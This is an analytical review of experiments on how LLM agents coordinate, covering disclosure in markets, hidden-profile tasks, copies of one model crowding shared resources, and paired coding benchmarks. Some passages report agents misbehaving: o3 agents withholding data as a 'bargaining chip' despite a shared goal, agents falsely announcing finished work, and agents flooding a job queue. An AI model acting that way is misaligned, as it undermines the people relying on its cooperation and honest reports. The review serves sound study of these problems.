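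Ilami and Heydari then fixed the number of links at 40 and varied who observed whom. In all three games with free-riding or crowding, the lowest-scoring arrangement was a "barbell", two close-knit clusters with a narrow bridge between them. It scored 13% to 33% below the best arrangement, in which a few agents had many links. But the barbell was clearly worse than every alternative only in the public goods game. In the other two of these games, it was about level with a network in which every agent had the same number of links. The arrangement mattered little in the remaining three games.

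Ilami and Heydari suggest that each cluster settled into its own bad habit and saw too little of the rest of the group to correct it. In many models of human cooperation, clusters promote cooperation, because cooperators who mostly meet each other earn more and others copy them. These agents never saw one another's earnings, so they couldn't tell which behaviour was worth copying.

### Knowing what the others want

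Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, studied what happens when agents learn how much the others value the goods they are trading. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In the main tests, copies of the same model played every role, and the prompts told each agent to maximise its own gain. There were three kinds of market and three levels of information, each of which added to the one before:

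| Market | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade: two agents swap goods | Own values | Which goods the other prefers | The other's exact values |
| Bargaining: a buyer and a seller agree a price for one item | Own value or cost | Whether any price would benefit both | The other's exact value or cost |
| Double auction: three buyers and three sellers name prices at once | Own value or cost | The order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | Everyone's exact values and costs |

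In the auctions, moving from coarse to full information reduced total gains for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%, Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5's only slightly, from 93.6% to 92.0%.

The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Suppose the item is worth 90, 80 and 70 to the three buyers and costs the three sellers 20, 30 and 40 to supply. Three trades would create gains of 70 + 50 + 30 = 150. If the agents don't know one another's figures and each tries for a margin of 10, the bids are 80, 70 and 60 and the asking prices are 30, 40 and 50, so all three pairs trade.

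Now suppose everyone sees all six figures. A price of 55 would split the gains equally in every pair, but each side can see that the other could accept a much worse price. The buyers bid 65, 50 and 50, and the sellers ask 45, 60 and 60. Only the first pair trades, so the group gets 70 of the possible 150. The other four agents get nothing, though each would have gained at least 15 at a price of 55.

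Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. With full information, sellers of every model set their asks further above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The auction still paired the right agents. If every profitable pair had traded, the gains would have exceeded 99% of the maximum for every model, so nearly all the loss came from pairs whose bids were lower than the asks. The loss was largest where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a wide gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost.

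The prompts asked for selfishness, but the losing agents in the example didn't serve their own interests well. Given the others' prices, any one of those four could have gained by conceding 10. This makes the auction less like a social dilemma and more like the friends choosing between a film and a concert, since everyone wants a deal but each prefers a different one. Self-interest made the agents demand more, and they then misjudged how far the other side would go. The auction had only one round, so they couldn't correct a bad guess. Erdogan and colleagues didn't run the auctions with agents that shared a goal, so the results don't show how much of the effect depends on the selfish instruction.

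Self-interest better explains some of the losses in trade. Each agent began with plenty of the good that the other preferred, and every unit that moved to the agent that valued it more added to the total gain. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents with coarse information swapped two units for two and reached the maximum total gain. With full information, one agent gave one unit and received two. It gained more by keeping a unit that was worth more to its partner, but the pair reached only 75% of the maximum. GPT-6 Sol agents showed a similar pattern in markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to do this. Full information raised the second agent's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered the first agent's by 22.5%.

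On average, however, Claude Sonnet 5's gains from trade rose with full information, from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum. GPT-6 Luna's also rose, from 68.9% to 79.0%, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 97.7% to 90.8% and GPT-5.1's from 97.2% to 88.4%. The models that improved had been missing good trades when they saw only rankings. Those that did worse were already close to the maximum, so exact values could do little except help them demand more. When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of goods from two to ten, good trades became harder to find, and full information helped nine of the ten models.

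In bargaining, agents with full information often reached more deals, but less equal ones. With four messages allowed, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, while the average equality score of its agreements fell from 0.84 (roughly a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (roughly a 94–6 split). An agent that knows its partner's limit can make an offer only slightly better for the partner than no deal. The price doesn't change the two sides' combined gain from a sale, so measured by combined gain, GPT-5.1's groups did better with full information.

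These effects also appeared between different models. When Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, full information reduced auction gains for all six combinations, by 5 to 15 percentage points. They ran every model at a low reasoning setting, though, and more reasoning might have led to either more accurate guesses or bolder demands.

### Facts that stay private

Agents may also fail because they say too little. Psychologists have long tested this in people with "hidden profile" tasks, where the shared facts favour a wrong answer and the facts that point to the right one are spread among the group. Suppose four agents must choose whether to evacuate people over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or to North Hill. They all know that both towns have shelter ready and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. But only one agent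 knows that the river is almost up to the bridge, and only another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The third agent knows that a supply truck is heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck's way, which together count against East Town. North Hill is the right choice because the road there is still open, but no agent can work this out alone.

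This task comes from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), which tested 15 models on 65 such problems. Agents in groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. On three of the tasks, people in groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. The gap was wider for GPT-4.1, which was right 23.3% of the time in groups and 73.3% of the time with all the facts.

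Anthropic ran a similar test with groups of four Claude agents, which chose between two options in areas such as hiring and investment. A majority picked the right option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 but in only 17% to 36% with the other models, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If all four agents had tossed coins, at least three would have picked the right option in about 31% of episodes. Most of the models did about as well as chance or worse, presumably because the facts they shared favored the wrong option. Mythos 5's result suggests that better models can largely overcome the problem, though even its groups did much worse than one fully informed agent.

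Li and colleagues found that agents struggled mainly with sharing what they knew, and could usually reach the right answer once they had all the facts. On 18 of their tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time after an ordinary discussion. When the researchers automatically added everything each agent knew to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 17.3% to 98.2%.

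Asking agents to share everything was less effective than sharing it automatically, and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks only from 23.3% to 46.7%. Longer discussions didn't reliably help, and accuracy was lower after 20 rounds than after 15. Adding agents to bring in more knowledge may also make discussion less effective. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although only a handful of tasks had groups of seven.

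An agent has little reason to mention information if it doesn't know that the others lack it. Players in Rocca and colleagues' word games made a similar error, acting as if their partners shared their knowledge. Li and colleagues found that weaker models agreed on an answer before the private facts were mentioned, while stronger ones noticed when a partner's fact was new to them and asked for more. Anthropic adds that agents may mention a fact but fail to press it once the group has formed a consensus.

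Early agreement also appears to be common outside tests designed to produce it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified failures in records of agents working together. Of 2,677 records in which the group reached its decision in a flawed way, agents settled on an answer too early in 1,913 and treated the others' agreement as evidence without checking the answer in 1,053.

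Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more would help with hidden profiles, but it would also make agents more likely to trust a liar. In another experiment by Anthropic, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and many models relied too much on the liar. Agents therefore need some way to check an unfamiliar claim.

### Help that costs nothing

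In the hidden-profile tasks, agents didn't know which of their facts the others lacked. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a public directory showed them who held what. The study gave ten copies of a model 100 pieces of information to share out, and each agent always had two tasks that needed four pieces each. Agents could request and send as much as they liked, kept a copy of whatever they sent, and were told in the prompt to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished tasks immediately.

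Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as the program and Claude Sonnet 4 65%, but OpenAI's o3 completed only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered o3's requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. The o3 agents had apparently treated a shared task as a negotiation. About 39% of their private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one note o3 called a piece of data a "bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

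The researchers also class the smaller o3-mini as a model that withholds, but this is less convincing. It answered nearly 95% of requests in the ordinary version and almost never wrote about withholding. If agents were willing and able to answer, having the system make the requests automatically should have helped, but o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%. Perhaps the large number of requests confused it.

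The researchers tested three remedies. The first was an explicit protocol that told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The second paid the sender a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece shared. The third hid public system messages, the other agents' revenues and the agent's own earlier private notes from each agent. The table shows how each remedy changed the number of completed tasks.

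| Model | Protocol | Bonus | Less visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

The bonus helped o3 most, as one would expect if o3 was bargaining, but o3 still completed only about half as many tasks as the program. The protocol helped every model, though it barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's output. It is also the easiest of the three to apply, because it doesn't change the payments or what agents can see.

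Hiding information seems to have made some agents less competitive. The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse because it had used the public signals to coordinate. That may be true, but the remedy also removed the model's own notes, and with five runs per condition the drop could be due to chance. All eight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may withhold less.

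### How much to reveal

These results don't support always telling agents more or always telling them less, so a designer could first ask what agents would do with the extra information. If each does best when the group agrees, showing them one another's actions is fairly safe. If each gains by free-riding or by using a resource that others are about to crowd, showing them only a summary of the group's results may be better. The designer would still need to test this on the models in use, since the same disclosure helped Claude Sonnet 5 in trade and hurt GPT-6 Sol.

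Detailed information can also go to a party with less reason to exploit it. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' trade experiments, a third copy of the model proposed a deal meant to maximise the two traders' total gain, which they could only accept or reject. This mediator came close to the maximum when it had both traders' exact values, whereas traders who negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values. With less information, direct negotiation beat the mediator, because the traders could learn about each other as they talked. The mediator also had a different goal and different rules, so who held the information doesn't fully explain its success.

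When agents share a goal but hold different facts, a designer can require them to share what they know. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the evidence and voted. Nobody had to know in advance which facts were missing. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 72.7%.

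The content of the messages matters as much as their number. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match, whatever it has seen. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these estimates, however many times they do it, but they can tell whether the connectors match if they name them. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) considers having agents exchange only the actions they propose, which takes little bandwidth. That could fail in the same way in the connector example, because an agent might propose the same action whichever connector it has seen.

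Sending all available information isn't always best. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual with the answer for every code. When messages had to be short, the pair was right in all 100 cases if the first agent sent its code and the second replied with the matching entry, but in only 74 if the second sent as much of the manual as would fit. When a manual of 1,024 entries fitted into one compressed message, the agent reading it found the right answer in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when allowed to reason for longer.

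A designer must also decide whether to tell agents that they lack some information. In El Mir and colleagues' stag hunt, agents cooperated much less when told in the prompt that they couldn't hear everyone. In Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 36.7% of the time when told that their information differed, compared with 23.3% when they weren't. Both tests were small, but the results are compatible. Doubt about the others gives an agent reason to play safe in a stag hunt and to ask questions in a hidden-profile task.

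## Experiments on what happens when many agents are copies of one model

An organisation that needs fifty agents will often run fifty copies of one model, since one model is easier to test and maintain than several. The copies start with the same tendencies, so theory predicts that they will coordinate easily when they need to make the same choice, but will crowd onto the same options when they compete for computing time, road space or, for AI investors, buyers in a falling market.

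### Why copies make the same choices

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software running it usually draws one at random. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probabilities, often concentrated on a few answers. Suppose a model names a new file "draft" 70% of the time and "notes" 30% of the time. Two copies then pick the same name with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Different instructions or experiences can lead copies to make different choices, but agents starting on a shared task may not differ in either.

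Anthropic has several times seen agents in groups of its own models make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch (a separate line of work) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another group, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

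Anthropic gives no comparable figures for people or for mixed groups of models, so these cases don't show how much of the conformity comes from using copies. The flooding of the job queue with millions of requests is especially hard to attribute to the agents' similarity, because each agent, like the clinics' agents, had a reason to ask more often when the others did. Agents built on different models might have flooded the queue too, though perhaps more slowly.

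### Matching and spreading out

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used the same 12 questions to measure both the benefit and the harm. The questions asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. In one version, players could give any valid answer. In the second, they had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the third, a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

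| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models understood the third task. Their written reasoning was mostly about choosing something obscure, but copies presumably tend to pick the same obscure things. Agreement ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, and models with built-in reasoning did better on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

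Copies of a model can still fail to coordinate when they try to predict each other's choices. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a Qwen model collect eight targets within ten steps, without communicating. In one version, an agent could take a target only if its partner chose a different one, and in another, both had to choose the same target. Agents that tried to predict their partner's choice were right more than 90% of the time when they had to match, but only about 30% of the time when they had to differ. Both copies make the same adjustment, like Mu and colleagues' agents with equal reasoning depth.

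Better reasoning can't eliminate collisions between two agents that draw independently from the same probabilities. With eight targets, they collide at least one time in eight, however the probabilities are set. To finish in four steps, the fewest possible, they must avoid colliding with eight targets left, then six, four and two. Their chance of doing so is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

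Copies of one model don't always coordinate well either. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* describes a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and its partner has to guess which. The first agent can signal with a light, but the two have not agreed whether "on" means cat or dog. It can also pay to let its partner see the animal, which is the safe choice. GPT-5.2 paid about 75% of the time. When the prompt added that the partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5%. The model behaved as if copies must share a convention, but it turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information.

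### Fifty copies on two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads over 60 rounds. Each road takes about 20 minutes when nearly empty and 100 when all 50 drivers use it, so an even split gives every driver a 60-minute trip.

Without a traffic report, almost all the agents switched roads together each morning, and journeys averaged 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the road that had been quieter the day before cut the average to 64 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other road, and journeys averaged 95 minutes.

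This split was not an equilibrium, because any of the 47 agents on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone to the road with 3. Staying was a mistake for each of them only because so many others stayed too. The agents knew their own travel times for the past five days, but the pattern was still there after 100 rounds.

Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw the tip and warning or only the previous day's travel times. Some people consistently took the quieter road and others consistently avoided it, which may be why the groups stayed balanced. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to use the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If something similar happened outside the laboratory, people who let agents choose for them would bear most of the delay.

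The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The warning also raised the averages for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by three to five minutes. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before answering, its average under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. However, agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road after the tip alone and averaged 92 minutes. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

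### Overload from similarity or from incentives

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* presents evidence from 43 runs that stronger models can do worse with a shared resource. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. With four agents and room for two, requests exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for larger models and 53.8% for smaller ones. The paper compares this with agents that request at random, just often enough for average demand to equal capacity. Such agents would exceed capacity in 31.25% of rounds in the same setup, and in 25.9% with three agents and room for one.

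The paper suggests that the agents made their requests together because they reasoned alike. But the scoring gave even independent agents a reason to request more often than the random ones. An agent gained a point if it requested and there was room, or if it held back and there was an overload. Otherwise it lost a point. If the other three agents decide by coin toss, requesting is right half the time, when at most one of them also requests, while holding back is right only one time in eight, when all three request. Each agent should therefore request.

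This pressure stops when requesting and holding back are equally good. If every agent requests with probability p, that means:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

The solution is p ≈ 0.65, which gives about a 57% chance that at least three of the four agents request. With three agents and room for one, the same reasoning gives p = 0.5 and an overload in 50% of rounds. Self-interested agents that choose independently and make no mistakes would therefore overload the four-agent system slightly more often than the smaller models did.

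The larger models' 72.5% is well above 57%, but independent agents would also reach 72.5% if each requested about 74% of the time. Other results in the paper also suggest that the agents requested too often, and give little sign that they were synchronised. In the three-agent runs, agents with an "optimist" prompt caused an overload in 89% of rounds and cautious agents in 25%. The correlations between the agents' choices were about as weak as those between coin tosses, although the measure counts agents that never change their choice as uncorrelated. Average demand was often too high, which correlation does not explain because it widens the swings around the average without raising it.

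The comparison between larger and smaller models is also weak. The runs differed in the agents' personalities and in how the experimenters added randomness, and the paper gives no margins of error. The models came from three developers, so this isn't a clean test of copies of one model, and some were as old as GPT-3.5. Another result is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% figure. The paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models in a category whose members contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. An overload occurs only when at least three of the four agents request, so if these are the same runs, the average should be at least 54%.

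### How group size changes the outcome

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested which option copies of one model would settle on when they had to match. In each encounter, two agents drawn at random from the group each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and nobody asked the group as a whole to agree, but nearly every group ended up using a single word.

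Flint and colleagues tested 11 pairs of words on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For every possible memory, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. For smaller groups, the simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Groups nevertheless settled on "African" 59.9% of the time with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100, and essentially always with 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where a slight lean in how the model responds to its memories determines the outcome. A group can also reverse an individual preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

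Outcomes would therefore vary across tests with ten GPT-4o agents, but not across tests with a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. This was not a coordination failure, because both words earned the same reward and the agents lost nothing by settling on either. It would be one if a large group reliably settled on the worse of two practices, such as retrying a failed request immediately when waiting would be better for everyone.

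### Ways to make copies differ

The simplest remedy is to let ordinary software make the choice at random. If 50 drivers each tossed a fair coin, their journeys would average 60.8 minutes, less than a minute above the ideal. No driver could expect to gain by ignoring the coin if the others followed it. In the resource game with four agents, however, an agent gains by requesting more often than the random rule specifies, so random choice is likely to work there only if the agents have a common owner or somebody enforces the rule.

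Models are less reliable at randomising for themselves. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies still gave the same answer 12% of the time, down from 27%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, had a smaller effect and also tended to make copies worse at matching answers.

Agents could also wait a random amount of time before starting or retrying, as computers on shared networks have done for decades. No published study seems to have tested this with LLM agents. It should help when many agents start in the same second, but it wouldn't have saved the job queue by itself, because agents that each send thirty requests a second send too many regardless of timing. They would also need a rate limit.

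In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, using different models reduced unwanted agreement from 27% to 9%, but it also reduced successful matching from 72% to 53%. Giving copies different personas made them somewhat more like people, but they still agreed far too often when they had to differ. Showing agents different things can have a much larger effect. When Yuan and colleagues reversed the list of targets for one of two agents with an ordinary prompt, success at dividing the targets rose from 41% to 95%, but success at choosing the same target fell from 97% to zero.

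Ezaki and colleagues got the shortest road journeys when they warned only some of the agents. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw the previous day's travel times, journeys averaged 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with 15 warned and 95 with all 20 warned. With five warned, the avoiders and the followers roughly balanced each other. An operator would have to find the right share by testing, because warning too many agents made journeys longer than warning none.

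Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on common practices, but does not report testing whether one would help. It expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and motivations and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. The agents that built so many ray tracers and compilers could already communicate, so a forum probably also needs a rule, such as having agents announce each project before starting it and reserving the project for the first agent to announce it.

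The best evidence is for fixed allocation. Yuan and colleagues gave both agents a procedure for working out from the scene whether to share or divide the targets, and which part belonged to which agent. With identical descriptions and the temperature at zero, pairs divided the targets successfully in only 0.7% of trials. Calling one agent "A0" and the other "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and calling them "leader" and "follower" raised it to 100%. Without labels, success reached only 11.3% even at the highest temperature. When the agents had to match, success remained at 100% with the labels. But labels need a procedure that uses them, since in a separate test at zero temperature, a leader and a follower without the procedure never finished dividing the targets.

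Stronger models may be able to work out such a procedure for themselves. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* reports that copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in two-player games where they had to choose differently, while several smaller models came close to the worst possible result. Copies with identical inputs couldn't have differed so reliably, so each copy of the two stronger models probably based its choice on which player it was.

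For the resource with room for two, an operator could let two of the four agents request in odd rounds and the other two in even rounds. There would be no overloads or waste, and each agent would average zero points a round, compared with −0.44 in the equilibrium where all four choose at random. But an agent waiting its turn loses a point whether it requests or not, so it has no reason not to request, and its request would deprive the other two of their points. Agents with different owners would therefore need someone to enforce the schedule as well as someone to set it.

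## Trials of agents working on shared tasks

In most of the games, each agent made one choice or a short series of choices. Agents working on a shared task can take hundreds of actions, exchange messages and repair their mistakes, so they have more chances both to go wrong and to recover. Researchers mostly test such agents on programming tasks, because they can check the result by running the program.

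### Two agents, two features, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, the two agents had to add different features to the same library. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, saw only its own assignment, and could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts. A pair succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features. For comparison, the researchers also assigned both features to a single agent.

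| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

Every model did worse in pairs than alone, although each agent in a pair had only half the work. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the gap. The work can be split successfully, since pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

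The exact percentages are less certain, because *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If nobody could have passed those, GPT-5's true pass rates would be about 67% alone and 39% in pairs. Both rates would rise in the same proportion, so the relative loss from working in pairs would stay the same.

For GPT-5, messages between agents raised the share of tasks that passed after an ordinary merge from 14% to 20%. After the researchers applied their methods for resolving clashes, the pass rate was 28% with or without messages. The agents often agreed on which lines each would edit without agreeing on what the code should do.

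In one task, agent A had to add a check for GUIDs, a type of long identification code, and agent B had to add a check for another type. A told B that its GUID check expected curly brackets around the code and warned that their changes would clash if B added the GUID check too. B replied that it would add the whole section, including A's check. B's version left out the brackets, the merged program kept that version, and the GUID tests failed.

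Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) presents this as B disregarding a warning. B may instead have been trying to prevent the clash, because merging software accepts two identical changes without reporting a conflict. Khatua and colleagues describe another failure in which an agent added its partner's setting as well as its own to avoid a conflict, then reported the wrong default value for the partner's setting. This approach works only if the copy is exact, and the agents didn't make sure of that in either case.

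### Wrong expectations, broken commitments and poor communication

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, which they call failures of expectation, one agent had clearly described its work but the other carried on as if it didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One announced that it had added two settings, but the merged code contained only one. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as a direct question the partner never answered.

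With only 50 cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for the largest category, so the order of the three causes is uncertain. The categories also overlap, because an agent that believes a false promise has a wrong expectation. Some of the broken commitments are closer to individual errors that spread than to strict coordination failures, because a false report of finished work is an error by one agent, even if it causes harm through the partner.

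The wrong expectations are harder to fix by sharing more information, because the partner had already received the information. In hidden-profile tasks, by contrast, groups failed mainly because agents left facts unsaid. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes the problem worse. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't check, but an agent working on a separate copy of the code has to rely on what its partner tells it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact lines they have agreed on, so that their partners can check what they promise.

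The gap has narrowed with newer models. The project's website, CooperBench (2026), reports a May rerun with GPT-5.5 in which single agents passed 56% of tasks and pairs with a shared code repository passed 51%, a difference small enough to be chance. The tools had also changed, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement. In 32% of tasks, both agents submitted identical code, having copied each other's work so thoroughly that they lost one of the two features.

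Teams with a leader passed 61% of tasks. The leader built one feature, waited for the other agent to finish, then combined the two and tested the result. In a smaller test, removing the shared task list cut passes from 31 out of 50 to 20 out of 48, and removing the shared notes cut them to 15 out of 46. Dropping the written rules of procedure did no harm. Teams with a leader did better than a single agent, but they used a second agent and took slightly longer, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds.

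Du and colleagues found that rules help more when software enforces them. After repeated problems, they had agents propose working rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes code that others rely on. They then gave rules learned this way to new agents on a different project. The average correctness score was 25% without the rules, 35% when the agents could read them, and 41% when software also enforced them. On 47 CooperBench tasks, pairs of agents using this system passed 28 and a single agent running the same model passed 26, whereas pairs without the system had done worse than a single agent.

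Larger groups seem to do worse, although part of the decline may come from the extra work. On 46 of the CooperBench tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each added agent brought its own feature, and every feature independently had the 83% chance of working implied by the two-agent result, success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four even if larger groups coordinated no worse. The actual drop was steeper. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of robots, found a milder decline, from 49% with two agents to 43% with four, and strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were comparatively stable.

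### Two halves of a maze

Programming tasks mix many skills. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task to isolate collaboration and tested 32 models on it. The study first appeared in November 2025, so its models are no longer current. Two agents each received a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, but together the maps showed every square. The agents had to agree on every move, but could describe the maze however they liked. Their score was roughly the share of the shortest route they completed. For example, they scored 0.75 if they stopped two steps short on an eight-step route.

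Davidson and colleagues also gave both half-maps to a single agent, so that it had the same information as a pair. Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than alone. The drop in performance was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

Two copies of Grok 3 misunderstood each other because one gave positions as row then column and the other read them as column then row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. The agents then disagreed about whether (1,2) was a wall because they meant different squares. As with the cars that pulled over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle, either convention would have worked if both agents had used it.

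The agent that spoke first strongly influenced the convention. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88, and two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39. A mixed pair averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation but only 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3 opened by listing every square with its coordinates, stating which corner it counted from and asking about the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a move to the right. When o3 replied to such a message, it partly adopted the same loose style and planned only a step or two ahead, although it could have refused any bad move.

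When o3 wrote only the opening message and a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini then took over from it, the pair still did much better than two copies of GPT-4.1 mini that had started by themselves. The longer the weaker agents had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped. An organisation that can afford a strong model for only part of a conversation should therefore probably use it at the beginning.

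Tracking their partners better can also reduce agents' need to communicate. In *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), agents kept an explicit record of what their partners knew and intended, and sent a message only when they expected a clash. In simulated transport and household tasks, they communicated 64–79% less than agents in the best competing system and finished the work 4–28% more efficiently.

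### Swarms that build and search

Anthropic tested much larger groups, asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game played in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which are proposed changes that are added to the main program only when somebody merges them.

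Agents running the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and both groups closed few of them. The share they merged fell steeply as the number of agents grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, but largely because they avoided editing the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

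Anthropic says the agents that avoided shared files were hardly working together. That may be too harsh, since dividing up the files is a sensible way to prevent the clashes that made so many CooperBench pairs fail. It becomes a weakness when a change affects many files. The merge rate doesn't show whether the work was any good. All the swarms produced bad games, with baffling controls and a pace that people couldn't follow. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste. It doesn't compare the games with one built by a single agent, so the trial can't show how much of the problem was poor coordination.

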